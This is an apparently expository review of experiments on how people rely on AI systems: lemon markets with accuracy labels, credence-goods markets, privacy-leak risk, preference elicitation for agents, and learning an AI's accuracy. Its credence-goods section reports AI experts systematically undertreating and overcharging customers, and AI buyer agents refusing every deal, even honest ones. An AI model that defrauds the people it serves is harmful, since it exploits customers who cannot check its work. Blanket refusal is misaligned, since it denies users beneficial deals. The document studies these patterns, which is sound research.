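These recommendations depend on how accurate the participant is. A system picked at random at the 30% density is right 67.5% of the time, so a participant who can spot fake reviews 75% of the time should do that task herself.

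### How often people delegated

Participants with and without labels together delegated 60% of decisions when the lemon density was 30%, 48% when it was 60% and 33% when it was 90%. They rightly delegated less as the density rose, but the change was much too small. An average participant who knew the density should have delegated everything at 30% and nothing at 90%.

Erlei and colleagues conclude that people use AI too little when lemons are rare and too much when lemons are common. But this pattern does not require two separate biases. Someone who decided by coin toss would also delegate too little when the best delegation rate is 100% and too much when it is 0%, because those are the only errors possible at each extreme.

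Partial disclosure had no measurable effect on how often people delegated. At the 60% density, where it should have mattered most, the estimated effect was slightly negative. For someone who would otherwise delegate half of her decisions, the margin of error rules out an increase to more than about 64%.

The result is less clear at the 30% density, where the estimate is positive but so imprecise that the same person's rate could have fallen to 40% or risen to over 80%. The share of people who delegated all ten decisions in a task was also 16 percentage points higher with labels. Labels may therefore have encouraged some delegation where lemons were rare.

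People had little reason to respond to the labels at the 60% density, because the labels turned an expected loss of 3 coins into an expected gain of 3, a difference of about two cents per decision. The test scores also appeared only when a participant moved the cursor over a system, so someone who had already decided to answer alone might never have seen them.

At the 90% density, participants with labels delegated no more than those without, so there is no sign that partial disclosure gave false reassurance. The labels could have done harm, because three out of four high scores belonged to lemons. A participant who took "90%" at face value would have delegated everything and lost heavily.

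### Which systems people chose

Participants who could see test scores chose much better systems. The table shows how often delegated decisions went to lemons. The last column is for a perfect label reader, who picks at random from the systems with high scores.

| Lemon density | Lemons chosen without labels | Lemons chosen with test scores | Perfect label reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32.1% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
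| 60% | 56.6% | 34.6% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 92.2% | 84.5% | 75% |

Choosing fewer lemons accounts for almost all of the extra money that people with labels earned. Picking a good system instead of a lemon earns a participant 22.5 more coins on average. At the 30% density, labels cut the share of lemons among delegated decisions by 26.6 percentage points, and people delegated about six of the ten decisions in each task. That predicts a gain of about 36 coins per task. The actual gain was 36.4, or slightly more than one extra right answer per ten decisions. The same calculation predicts 24 coins at the 60% density, where the actual gain was 23.8, and 6 coins at the 90% density, where the actual gain was 8, too small to distinguish from chance.

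Labels made up for nearly two thirds of the earnings lost when the share of lemons doubled from 30% to 60%. Compared with people who had no labels when the share was 30%, people who faced a 60% share earned 39 fewer coins per task without labels and 14 fewer with them. The paper describes the labels as strong enough to offset the doubling, which is a stronger claim than its regression supports.

### Did people read labels less well when lemons were common?

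Erlei and colleagues report that people who saw labels chose lemons about as rarely as possible at the 30% density, but 15 percentage points too often at 60% and 55 points too often at 90%. They suggest the labels may take more mental effort to interpret when more of them are ambiguous.

Those gaps imply that the lowest achievable shares were about 20% and 30%, which are the shares of high-scoring lemons among all ten systems. But someone who avoids low scores chooses among fewer systems. At the 90% density, she chooses among four, three of them lemons, so she picks a lemon 75% of the time even if she reads the labels perfectly. Participants chose lemons only about 1 percentage point more often than a perfect label reader at the 60% density, and 9.5 points more often at 90%.

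The claim therefore holds in a much weaker form. If people who chose a high score did so at random, then nearly two in five delegated decisions at the 90% density went to systems whose low score showed they were lemons. At the 60% density, only about one in fifty did.

This could have happened even if people found the labels no harder to understand. Someone who read the labels perfectly and knew that 90% of systems were lemons would have stopped delegating, so the people who continued were probably worse at reading labels than average, a possibility the researchers also mention. In addition, high-scoring systems at this density were right only about a third of the time, so a participant who had watched several fail might have tried a low-scoring one to see if it was any better.

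At the 30% density, people chose lemons 5.5% of the time, though the best rate they should have been able to achieve using the labels was 12.5%. They delegated roughly 900 decisions with labels at this density, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. Some unintended cue may have helped them.

### Which failure cost more

The researchers also compared the earnings of people who delegated more with those of people who delegated less, adjusting for how accurate each person was alone. We can use their regression to estimate how earnings per task would differ between someone who delegated all ten decisions and someone who delegated none.

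| Lemon density | Without labels | With test scores |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +72 coins | +116 coins |
| 60% | −3 coins | +51 coins |
| 90% | −93 coins | −79 coins |

People lost money by delegating too little at the 30% density and too much at the 90% density. At the 60% density, how much they delegated made almost no difference without labels, but with labels those who delegated more did better. People with labels delegated no more often than people without them, so they missed part of the benefit. Partial disclosure reduced their reliance on lemons but made declining the AI more costly.

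These figures are less reliable than the comparisons between groups, because participants chose how much to delegate. People who delegated a lot may have differed in other ways from people who delegated little.

### What people learned about the market

Participants without labels had 30 chances to learn how common lemons were. At the 30% density, someone who delegated ten decisions would typically see about seven right answers. That result is about 160 times as likely at the 30% density as at 90%, so an ideal learner would quickly rule out the 90% density. But it is only about 3.5 times as likely at 30% as at 60%. Even an ideal learner would need many more decisions to tell those two densities apart, so participants' slow learning is partly excusable.

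The researchers asked participants twice during each task how many of the ten systems they thought were lemons. Participants guessed too high when 30% of the systems were lemons and too low when 60% or 90% were, and their guesses did not improve significantly over time. Guesses would follow the same pattern if participants had learned little and stayed near the middle of the scale, so this is not good evidence that they were pessimistic in one market and optimistic in the others.

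Their behaviour changed slightly more than their stated beliefs. In the researchers' model, a participant without labels who first delegated half of her decisions would be delegating about 67% by the last round at the 30% density, and about 39% at the 90% density.

Participants who answered alone found out whether they were right, but not how an AI would have done. Someone who gave up on AI after two bad results therefore stopped learning about the market, much like the user in Gans's abstention trap. At the 30% density, about one in ten people who delegated their first two decisions blind would see both go wrong.

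### Which people delegated

In the loan and review tasks, participants who did better alone than they would have by delegating in the market were generally less likely to delegate, as they should be. Labels did not strengthen this link. Erlei and colleagues conclude that partial disclosure led people to better systems but did not make them more rational about when to use one.

But this was a weak test of rationality, because the researchers could measure a person's accuracy only on the decisions she made herself. At the 30% density, between 24 and 30 of the 100 participants are missing from the analysis of each task, presumably because they delegated all ten decisions. Someone who delegated nine decisions and got the tenth right would count as 100% accurate. This could explain an odd result in the full-disclosure group, where people classed as better than a good AI delegated more than the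 others did in the skin and review tasks.

The researchers also measured four traits. Participants who were more familiar with a task delegated slightly less. Those who enjoy exploring how technical systems work, a trait called affinity for technology, also delegated less. A participant one standard deviation above average on this trait had about a quarter lower odds of delegating than an average participant. Neither willingness to take risks nor self-rated AI literacy predicted how much participants delegated.

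The traits were weakly related to earnings. An increase of one standard deviation in willingness to take risks was associated with about 7 fewer coins per task, and the same increase in technology affinity with 4 or 5 fewer. AI literacy was associated with about 4 more coins, and task familiarity had no clear effect. Even the largest of these differences is worth less than a quarter of one right answer in ten. All of them shrink and lose statistical significance once the analysis accounts for people's own accuracy and how much they delegated.

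Most participants rated themselves as unfamiliar with all three tasks, especially the skin images, so the study says little about how experts would behave.

### Refusing a system known to be good

In the full-disclosure group, nine of the ten systems were lemons and participants could see which one was good. They delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. When they delegated, they chose the good system 92.3% of the time.

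With full disclosure, these participants still earned about 91 coins more per task than people without labels at the same density, or roughly three extra right answers in ten. They earned about as much as people with only partial disclosure at the 30% density. But the researchers estimate that they lost an average of 147 coins over the whole study by not delegating everything, about 18% of the 810 coins that someone could expect from always using the good system.

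Hidden quality cannot explain this under-reliance, because the quality was no longer hidden. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as explanations, but their experiment does not distinguish between them.

The effort of searching may also have played a part. The good system was in a different place each time, and participants saw its labels only when they moved the cursor over it. Someone checking the systems one by one would have to look at 5.5 on average to find it for each decision. The expected reward was 10.5 coins, or about 3.5 cents. Some people may reasonably have chosen to save time by guessing.

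Search costs are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. With partial disclosure at the 30% density, eight of the ten systems had high scores, so finding one took almost no effort. Choosing one gained 7.69 coins on average, yet people at that density still kept about 40% of decisions for themselves. Data on how many systems people inspected might have helped settle this, but the paper's text and the signs in its table appear inconsistent about which groups inspected more. Testing full disclosure at a lower density would be more informative, because good systems would be easy to find.

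The 57.7% figure is also imprecise because it comes from only 30 people. If individual delegation rates had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the margin of error would be about 11 points. The true average could then be anywhere from about 47% to 69%, which is still far below 100%.

### What the market leaves out

The lemons in this experiment were worse than a coin toss, which affects several of the results. On a yes-or-no question, a system that is right 15% of the time is as informative as one that is right 85% of the time, because the user can do the opposite of what it recommends. Participants could not do this because they had to commit to an AI before seeing its answer. If they could have seen a known lemon's answer before deciding, it would have been almost as useful as a good system.

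If lemons were right half the time, choosing a system blindly at the 60% density would gain 3.3 coins on average instead of losing 3. At the 90% density, it would lose 0.3 coins instead of 9.75. Much of the behaviour that counts as over-reliance in this experiment would then be sensible or nearly harmless. The full-disclosure result depends much less on how accurate lemons are, because a known good system would still be worth 10.5 coins more than answering alone.

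The price was also fixed and good suppliers could not leave the market, so the experiment cannot show whether Akerlof's spiral would follow. Participants never had to decide whether to buy a licence, and people may be more careful about spending money than about a free click.

Because the pool changed after every decision, sellers had no reputations. A lawyer can keep an AI assistant that has worked well and drop one that has not, so she would probably end up with a bad system less often than the participants did. The experiment better models someone choosing an unfamiliar tool for a single job.

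No seller could influence the labels. The researchers specified that one third of lemons would get high scores, and their benchmark assumes that buyers know this. A buyer who doesn't know how often bad systems get good scores cannot do the Bayesian calculation, even if she knows the lemon density. If sellers could tune their systems to the test, more lemons would get high scores. At the 60% density, an average participant would no longer benefit from acting on a high score once more than about 58% of lemons had one.

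The participants were also unusually well prepared. They practised each task twice, and only those who answered every question about the instructions correctly could go on to the main study. Buyers without this training would probably make less use of such labels.

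## Experiments on hidden objectives, data risks and mismatched instructions

In the laboratory market for good and bad systems, only each AI's accuracy was hidden from buyers. But an accurate assistant can still be a bad choice if it puts its supplier's profit ahead of the user's interest, exposes her data, or acts on a wrong idea of what she wants. Researchers have run experiments on each of these problems.

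### Whose interest the AI serves

Erlei studied markets for expert services, which are credence goods because customers cannot tell what they need. Four experts compete for four customers in a single round. Each customer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the expert can tell which. Customers get 10 points if their problem is solved and nothing if it isn't. An expensive treatment costs the expert 6 points and solves either problem, while a cheap one costs 2 and solves only small problems. Experts post a price for each treatment, in whole points, and customers then choose an expert or stay out of the market and keep 1.6 points.

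Suppose no rule restrains the experts, and a customer expects the worst, which is to get the cheap treatment every time and be billed at the higher price. The cheap treatment works half the time, so it is worth 5 to her on average. At a price of 3 she expects to gain 2, which beats staying out. At a price of 4 she would expect to gain only 1 and would stay out. The expert gains 1 at a price of 3, because the treatment costs 2. In theory, competition therefore pushes the higher price down to 3, and every customer enters, expecting the expert to cheat. She isn't over-relying, since she accounts for the cheating when she decides to enter. But customer and expert together gain only 3 on average, half of what honest treatment would yield.

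Erlei compared this market with two others. Under verifiable treatment, experts can charge only for the treatment they gave. An expert who charges 3 and 7 earns 1 either way and has no reason to choose the wrong treatment, so customers should be reassured when the profit on both treatments is equal. Under liability, experts must solve the problem, but they can still bill a small problem as a big one. In theory, every customer enters the market under either rule, and each group earns the full 24 points.

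About 300 people played as customers of human experts, and about 600 others faced AI experts. The AI was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, instructed to maximise the expert's payoff. The table shows results for the version whose only information was the rules of the game. Earnings are group totals, and four customers who all stayed out would earn a total of 6.4.

| Rule | Expert | Customers who entered | Share of possible value realised | Customers' earnings | Experts' earnings |
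|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Human | 66% | 61% | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| None | AI | 44% | 37% | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Verifiable treatment | Human | 67% | 65% | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| Verifiable treatment | AI | about 52% | 39% | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Liability | Human | 78% | 84% | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| Liability | AI | 78% | 84% | 7.6 | 12.4 |

The AI experts' profits imply the 52% figure. Earnings in the human markets total only about three quarters of what the shares of value imply, perhaps because some groups had fewer than four customers. If so, the AI's apparent advantage for experts under verifiable treatment disappears, but its advantage under liability remains large.

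### Why human experts kept more customers

Human experts mostly charged far more than 3, and the most common pair of prices without a rule was 4 and 8. At those prices, a customer earns 4 on average with an honest expert and loses 3 with one who gives the cheap treatment and charges 8. She should enter only if she thinks the chance of honest treatment is at least 66%. Many customers trusted experts that much, and their trust was largely justified, since only 15 to 20% of human experts overcharged, although about 30% planned to defraud at least one of their four customers.

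Following its instruction, the AI gave every customer the cheap treatment unless the rules forbade it. Without a rule, it also billed every customer at the higher price of 5. Entering was then worth nothing on average, so the 44% of customers who entered over-relied on the AI, and the rest were right to stay away.

Customers were also slow to react to worse terms. Erlei gave data on 300 earlier transactions to two other versions of the AI. One received transactions between humans and the other transactions between AIs, and both raised the higher price to 7. Entering at that price meant an average loss of 2, yet 47 to 50% of customers still entered. Customers as a group made a small loss.

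The version with human data led customers to make a different mistake under verifiable treatment. It charged 4 and 8, which gave it the same margin on both treatments. Human experts were usually honest at such prices. Customers took the prices as a sign that the AI would be honest too, and 66% of them entered, about as many as with human experts. The AI gave the cheap treatment anyway, although it gained nothing by doing so.

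Liability removed the difference in participation, since customers no longer had to trust anyone to solve the problem. But the AI still overcharged. It charged 8 for every problem, which left customers 2 each, just above what they could get by staying out.

Erlei also simulated markets in which AI systems played the customers. Without liability, none of these customers entered the market, even when the experts' AI was instructed to maximise the joint payoff and would have treated them honestly. With liability, all of them entered. A cautious AI buyer that protects its user from dishonest sellers can therefore also make her miss a good deal with an honest one.

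### Why disclosing the AI's objective helped

In a further experiment, human experts could delegate their pricing and treatment decisions to the AI, and a large majority did. Each expert decided whether to delegate twice under every rule, once when the AI would always maximise the expert's payoff and once when the expert could choose its instruction. Letting experts choose the instruction raised delegation by 6 to 9 percentage points. The most popular instructions were to maximise the expert's own payoff and to maximise the joint payoff of expert and customer, while about a fifth of delegating experts chose fairness between expert and customer.

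Erlei then showed the AI's objective to some of the 610 customers and hid it from the rest. The results without any rule are below, with earnings now given per person.

| AI's objective | Customers could see it | Customers who entered | Share of possible value realised | Earnings per customer | Earnings per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by expert | Yes | 80% | 74% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Chosen by expert | No | 66% | 52% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
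| Always self-interested | Yes | 56% | 52% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Always self-interested | No | 70% | 51% | 1.2 | 1.9 |

An AI that maximises the joint payoff has no reason to leave a big problem unsolved, because solving it creates a joint gain of 4, while the cheap treatment wastes its cost of 2. It can still overcharge, since that moves money from customer to expert without changing the total. But this AI's higher price was 8, so a customer who knew its objective could count on a gain of 2 without trusting the expert, even if she expected to be overcharged.

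Disclosure also changed which AI customers chose. When objectives were hidden, the self-interested AI looked like the best offer because it charged at most 5, and 53% of the customers who entered chose it. When customers could see the objectives, only 11% chose it, and the share choosing an AI that maximised the joint payoff rose from 20% to 58%. Hidden objectives had let the worst experts win customers on price, much as sellers of bad cars undercut sellers of good ones in Akerlof's market for lemons.

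Where every AI was self-interested, disclosure created no extra value overall. Without it, customers earned 1.2 on average, less than they would have earned by staying out. Disclosure deterred customers, and their average earnings rose to 2.1. Disclosure therefore reduced over-reliance in both settings, but it could reduce under-reliance only where some experts had chosen a better objective.

The experimenter guaranteed that every disclosed objective was true. Erlei points out that if suppliers could claim any objective, even the self-interested ones would claim to care about customers, and buyers would learn nothing from the claim. The experts also did not know that customers might see their choice of objective. If they had known, more of them might have picked one that attracts business.

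### The risk to the user's data

A user may also decline a capable and honest assistant because she fears what could happen to her data. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) gave 610 people a choice between two baskets of goods on a simulated shopping site. The standard basket paid 20 coins and the AI-personalised basket paid 35, with 50 coins worth a dollar. To get the personalised basket, participants had to share three facts about themselves. These facts might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm, which would then charge the participant 30 coins more for a later purchase.

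Half of the participants knew that the probability of a leak was 30%. The others faced ambiguity, knowing only that it lay between 10% and 50%. At 30%, the expected cost of a leak is 9 coins, which makes the personalised basket worth 26 on average. Even at 50% it is worth 20, the same as the standard basket. A participant who cared only about average earnings would therefore have had no reason to refuse it.

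That calculation assumes that she would still buy at the higher price. The later purchase was worth 150 coins to her and cost 100 without a leak and 130 with one. Someone willing to pay 100 but not 130 would lose the whole gain of 50 coins after a leak. For that person, the two baskets are worth the same at a leak probability of 30%. Many participants refused high prices, so some of those who declined the AI were not under-relying.

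People might also avoid the AI because they dislike unknown odds of any kind. To separate this from worry about privacy, Erlei and colleagues gave a third of participants a neutral lottery. They also shared their data and faced the same surcharge with the same probability, but the surcharge came from a random draw to decide who would pay for the AI service. Any difference between the lottery and the leak, at the same odds, must come from how people feel about leaks. The remaining participants shared either their gender, age and income range or their measured attitudes to risk, waiting and sharing money. The table shows how many chose the AI.

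| Cause of the possible surcharge | Probability known to be 30% | Probability between 10% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral lottery | about 50% | 56% |
| Leak of preferences | about 50% | 42% |
| Leak of demographic data | about 50% | 34% |

The paper gives only the rounded figure for the known probability, where 160 of 308 people chose the AI overall. Adoption fell only when people faced a possible leak and did not know its probability. Neither a dislike of ambiguity nor a dislike of leaks was enough by itself to put people off, since adoption in the neutral lottery did not fall when the odds became vague, and adoption at the known 30% was not lower for leaks than for the lottery.

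The evidence for this conclusion is stronger for demographic data. With about 100 people in each group, the margin of error for comparing the effect of a leak under the two kinds of odds is about 20 percentage points. The extra drop was about 22 points for demographic data and 14 for preferences, so the 14-point drop could be due to chance. The difference between the two types of data was not statistically significant either.

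Erlei and colleagues suggest that vague odds make people pessimistic. Someone who believes the probability is close to 50% expects to gain almost nothing from the AI, so even a slight dislike of leaks can lead her to turn it down. Participants reported much stronger feelings of betrayal about a leak than about losing the lottery. But general pessimism should have lowered adoption in the neutral lottery too, since about half the participants already turned down the AI at 30%. The pessimism would therefore have to be specific to leaks. The researchers asked participants what probability they had in mind, and the answers could test this idea, but the paper does not report them.

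### What people would pay for a privacy label

Participants could then bid up to 30 coins for a label that would rule out a leak in a second round. The computer drew a random price in the same range, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at the drawn price. Under this procedure, participants do best by bidding exactly what the label is worth to them.

The label was worth 15 coins, the difference between the two baskets, to someone who had declined the AI. To someone who had used the AI, it was worth the harm she expected from a leak, which had to be less than 15 coins or she would not have used the AI. Users should therefore have bid less than non-users, but they bid more, averaging 17.7 coins against 13.6. A user who pays more than 15 coins for the label ends up worse off than if she had taken the standard basket.

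The researchers conclude that people are willing to pay the full cost of protection against leaks, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. People in the neutral lottery, who bid to avoid a random surcharge, offered about as much as those who faced a leak, so the bids may reflect a wish for certainty of any kind. The average bid was also close to 15, the middle of the permitted range, as it would be if people had bid at random.

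Bids became more specific to privacy once participants learned their outcomes. People whose data had leaked raised their bids by about 3 to 4 coins, while people who had lost the lottery barely changed theirs.

In the second round, 80% of those who had bought the label used the AI, compared with 43% of the others. People who had suffered a leak or a surcharge were also much more likely to use it, but they had all chosen the AI in the first round, since only its users could suffer either. Their existing willingness to use it is a simpler explanation than the researchers' suggestion that people may get used to leaks.

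### How well the AI knows the user

An AI agent also has to know what its user wants. Someone who asks for the cheapest flight may get one with a very long layover because she didn't think to rule out long layovers. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether people convey their preferences better by describing them or by letting the AI see their past choices.

Their 267 participants chose between two lotteries in each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them in similar pairs. They could look back at their own choices while writing. The researchers gave the choices to one agent and the instructions to another, both built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Participants later made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would use these to score the agents.

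The agent with the past choices matched 74% of a participant's new choices, and the agent with the prompt matched 71%. An agent that knew nothing about the participant matched 65%, so the prompt gave about two thirds as much improvement as the past choices. Two past choices were enough to equal the prompt, but only if they came from the harder pairs. In easy pairs one lottery is clearly better and almost everyone picks it, so those choices reveal little. A standard economic model of risk-taking, fitted to the same 13 choices, matched 75%, which suggests that the agent was using the data about as well as possible.

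Ellis and Huang attribute the gap to the difficulty of putting preferences into words. They had Claude write a prompt from each participant's choices, under the same instructions. An agent using these prompts matched 73%, statistically indistinguishable from the agent given the choices themselves, so a prompt can carry the necessary information. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters and the participants' only 239, so part of the problem may be that people wrote too little. But not every AI writes better prompts than people do. When the researchers repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, its prompts matched only 71%.

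The gap was largest for people whose choices are hard to summarise. For example, someone might prefer a certain $10 to an 80% chance of $15, but prefer a 20% chance of $15 to a 25% chance of $10. The second pair divides both chances in the first by four, so the standard theory of rational choice predicts the same preference in both. Participants who never showed such reversals did about equally well with either agent. Those who showed four did better with the agent that had their past choices, by about 7 percentage points. A rule such as "take the safer option" would misdescribe these people, but their past choices include the exceptions.

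### Whether people pick the better agent

Before making their new choices, participants decided which of the two agents should act for them. The agent with the past choices did better for 46% of them, the agent with the prompt did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Leaving out the ties, 56% of participants picked the better agent, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance. Always picking the agent with the past choices would have been right about 62% of the time.

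Participants' mistake was mainly in their beliefs about how well the agents had done. When asked to guess each agent's score, 82% guessed that the one they had chosen scored at least as high as the other. But participants greatly overestimated the difference, and those who chose their own prompt wrongly thought it was ahead on average.

This is a demanding test, though. The two agents disagreed on only about three of the 13 questions, so chance often determined which one did better. Even a participant who knew which agent suited her better in the long run would often have picked the one that did worse. A wrong pick also made little difference, because the average gap of 3 percentage points is less than half a question in 13.

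A user could give an agent both her choices and her instructions instead of deciding between them, but she can't see which of the two a system will favor when they conflict, and this also varies between systems. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Someone who switched from one to the other could get different decisions without changing anything she told it.

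### From one-shot games to real services

These experiments randomly assigned what each participant saw, so they can show that a piece of information is enough to change behaviour. They are a much weaker guide to the size of such effects in real services, where people have more at stake and deal with the same supplier repeatedly.

The personalised basket offered an expected gain of 6 coins, or 12 cents, which gives people little reason to calculate carefully. Human experts also gave up little by being honest, since charging 8 instead of 4 for a small problem gained them only 4 points. Fewer might resist overcharging if it brought in thousands of dollars. The relative success of human experts without a rule is therefore one of the less certain results. The benefit of liability does not depend on honesty, but the experiment enforced liability perfectly. A real customer who never learns whether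 an assistant missed a clause cannot hold the supplier to account.

A single round most resembles a one-off purchase, such as a contract review from a firm the buyer will never use again. The prospect of repeat business should reduce only the kinds of fraud that customers eventually notice.

People would probably react more strongly to real leaks than to those in the data experiment, as Erlei and colleagues expect. The experiment's leaks reached only an algorithm and had a known price, whereas a real leak may expose private facts to other people, with unpredictable consequences.

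Repeated use could also narrow the gap between the two agents in Ellis and Huang's experiment. Their participants wrote one prompt and never saw what the agent did with it. Someone who uses an assistant every week can correct her instructions after a bad decision, but only if she notices it.

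## Experiments on how people learn an AI's accuracy

A user who notices an AI assistant's mistakes has to decide how much less to trust it, and whether to trust it less on other kinds of work too. Researchers have compared how people make these judgments with how an ideal learner would.

### How an ideal learner updates

Suppose the lawyer believes that an assistant is right 60% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen it get 6 answers out of 10 right. Her belief is then worth 10 observations. If the next answer is right, the record becomes 7 out of 11 and her belief should rise to 63.6%. If it is wrong, the record becomes 6 out of 11 and her belief should fall to 54.5%. In general, a belief worth *n* observations should move by

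*(outcome − belief) / (n + 1)*

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each result adds an observation, so later results should move her less than early ones.

People should revise their estimate of an AI's accuracy more after a surprising result. Someone who believes an assistant is right 80% of the time should change that estimate four times as much after a wrong answer as after a right one. People who give up on an algorithm after seeing it err (algorithm aversion) are overreacting only if their estimates fall further than the formula implies.

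### One assistant, three tasks

Biswas and colleagues used this formula to judge 240 US adults, who made 7,200 decisions with the help of a simulated assistant. Each participant did ten grammar checks, ten one-day travel plans and ten questions about pictures, with the three tasks in random order. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. For each decision, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw both the correct answer and the AI's answer, even if they had not delegated. A lack of feedback therefore cannot explain slow learning here, though it can slow learning in Gans's model and in the laboratory market with lemons.

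Before each task, participants estimated how likely the AI was to be right, and what their estimate would be after one right answer and after one wrong one. Under the formula, those last two estimates should differ by 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of observations the participant's current belief is worth. For example, a difference of 10 percentage points means the belief is worth 9 observations. The researchers could therefore calculate how much each participant should change their estimate after each result.

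Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. Suppose the lawyer starts the grammar task believing the AI is right 60% of the time, with that belief weighted as 10 observations, and the AI then gets 3 of 10 answers right. An ideal learner would finish at 9 out of 20, or 45%. If she moved half as far as the ideal learner after every answer, she would finish at 52.5%, still expecting the AI to be right more often than wrong on a task where it was usually wrong.

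The true rate may be closer to the ideal than the estimate of one half. People may overestimate how much a single result would sway them, in which case the formula sets too high a standard. Random errors in the hypothetical answers also make the estimated rate too low. Some participants gave answers that made no sense, such as predicting that a right answer from the AI would lower their opinion of it, and the strictest quality check left only 3,430 updates to analyse. The result hardly changed when the researchers filled the gaps with assumed values of *n*, so it does not depend on dropping those participants. But their method compares reactions to right and wrong answers within a task, so it does not directly measure how far beliefs had moved by the end.

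### How much experience carries over

Participants whose opinion of the AI was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an opinion 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues call this carryover irrational because the tasks were unrelated.

Some of this link may not come from experience, because a person who thinks well of AI in general will rate it highly on every task. When the researchers compared each participant only with herself, the link fell to 0.4 points per 10 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. But this check is biased towards underestimating the link. Someone who happens to start her second task with a high opinion tends to end it with one too, so her opinion before the third task looks low by comparison.

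The random order of the tasks gives better evidence, because a person's general optimism cannot affect which task she does first. The researchers estimated that 10 points more accuracy on the previous task raised the next starting belief by 0.9 points, a modest effect. Participants who came from the picture questions, where the AI was right 90% of the time, therefore started about 5 points higher than those who came from grammar, where it was right 30% of the time.

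Even this figure may not be due to accuracy alone, because the AI was always most accurate on pictures and least accurate on grammar. Participants may have been impressed by an AI that could interpret a picture, however accurate it was. Biswas and colleagues wanted each person to experience all three accuracy levels, but they could have done that and still varied which task had which level.

### When carry-over is reasonable

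Starting afresh is the right policy only for a user who is sure that an AI's performance on one task reveals nothing about its performance on another. Suppose instead that she is equally unsure about both tasks and expects the AI's accuracy on them to be correlated. Then, under a simple linear model,

*change in belief about the new task = correlation × change in belief about the old task*

If an ideal learner expects a correlation of 0.3 between the quality of an AI's grammar and that of its travel plans, a 10-point rise in her opinion of its grammar should raise her opinion of its travel plans by 3 points. Biswas and colleagues observed about as much carry-over as she would show if she expected a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4.

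Participants also had little other information about how accurate the AI would be on a new task. Once the researchers controlled for people's opinions of the AI at the end of the previous task, starting beliefs were about the same for all three tasks, although the AI was three times as accurate on pictures as on grammar. People who cannot tell in advance which tasks an AI does well have good reason to judge it by its record on other tasks.

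Users can still overestimate how uniform an AI's accuracy is across topics. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics, and estimated how well another person or an AI had done on the same questions. The researchers chose AI systems whose scores on each topic were similar to those of the people in the comparison, but participants expected the AI's scores to vary less from topic to topic than a person's.

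Participants also expected the AI to do better overall. Without feedback, they rated the AI 3 points out of 12 above themselves, and other people only 0.8 points above. Those who learned the true score after every set of questions adjusted their ratings quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. After 16 sets, they still rated the high-scoring AI about 0.6 points above people with similar scores.

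### From belief to delegation

In the three-task experiment, participants delegated more when they thought the AI was more accurate and less when they were more confident in themselves. The paper's introduction states that self-confidence made no difference once beliefs about the AI were held constant, but the regression that includes both shows a clear effect of each, with a slightly larger effect for beliefs about the AI.

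Neither effect is as strong as the delegation rule implies. A participant might delegate half her decisions when she rates herself and the AI equally. If her opinion of the AI then rose by 25 points and her confidence in herself fell by 25, the regression predicts that she would delegate about 70% of the time. If she followed her own ratings, she would delegate every time. Better information about an AI's accuracy may therefore improve people's beliefs more than their decisions.

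### People who start out trusting

People can begin with very different beliefs about the same assistant's accuracy. Before the experiment, Biswas and colleagues measured participants' dispositional trust, a general tendency to trust automated systems, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each extra point was associated with an expected accuracy about 8 percentage points higher, so a person who scored 4 typically expected accuracy about 17 points higher than a person who scored 2.

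Slow updating would preserve much of this difference. Suppose each person's initial belief carried as much weight as 10 observations, and both then saw the same 10 results. Ideal learning would halve the gap to about 8 points, but if they updated only half as far as they should, about 13 points would remain. The trusting user would then be more likely to over-rely on a poor assistant, and the sceptical user to under-rely on a good one.

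Participants with higher AI literacy, measured by a questionnaire, also began with slightly more optimistic beliefs about the AI's accuracy. They did not reliably delegate more, whereas people with higher dispositional trust did, even after the researchers accounted for their current beliefs. These are correlations, and a trusting person may have had better experiences with automation.

### Choice independence

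Other experiments have tested whether people's use of an AI for one task depends on how well it does another. The relevant principle, which economists call choice independence, comes from an axiom of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Under this axiom, someone who prefers X to Y should also prefer a lottery that gives X with probability *p* to one that gives Y with probability *p*, if both give Z otherwise. Z is the same in both lotteries, so it should not affect her choice. By analogy, a lawyer who would delegate leases to an AI assistant should do so no matter how badly it translates poetry.

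Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, gave participants two unrelated prediction tasks, one within their area of expertise and one outside it. The AI either made the best possible predictions in both tasks or made systematic errors in one. When the AI erred in the task outside their expertise, participants relied on it less in the task within their expertise, although it still predicted better than they did there. When it erred in the task within their expertise, they relied on it more in the other task.

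The second result shows that an AI's errors do not always make people distrust it more broadly. Participants may have thought of the AI as a colleague who was strong where they were weak, though the result alone does not establish this.

These reactions are harder to defend than the carry-over in the three-task experiment, because participants had precise information about the AI's errors in each area. Someone who already knows how well an assistant handles leases learns nothing useful from its translations. Users outside the laboratory seldom know this much, and they may have to judge an AI on familiar work because they cannot check it on anything else. *Mind the Gap!* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2025) describes an experiment by Pareek and colleagues in which people decided how much to trust an AI on unfamiliar items based on how it had handled familiar ones.

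### A writing assistant in two languages

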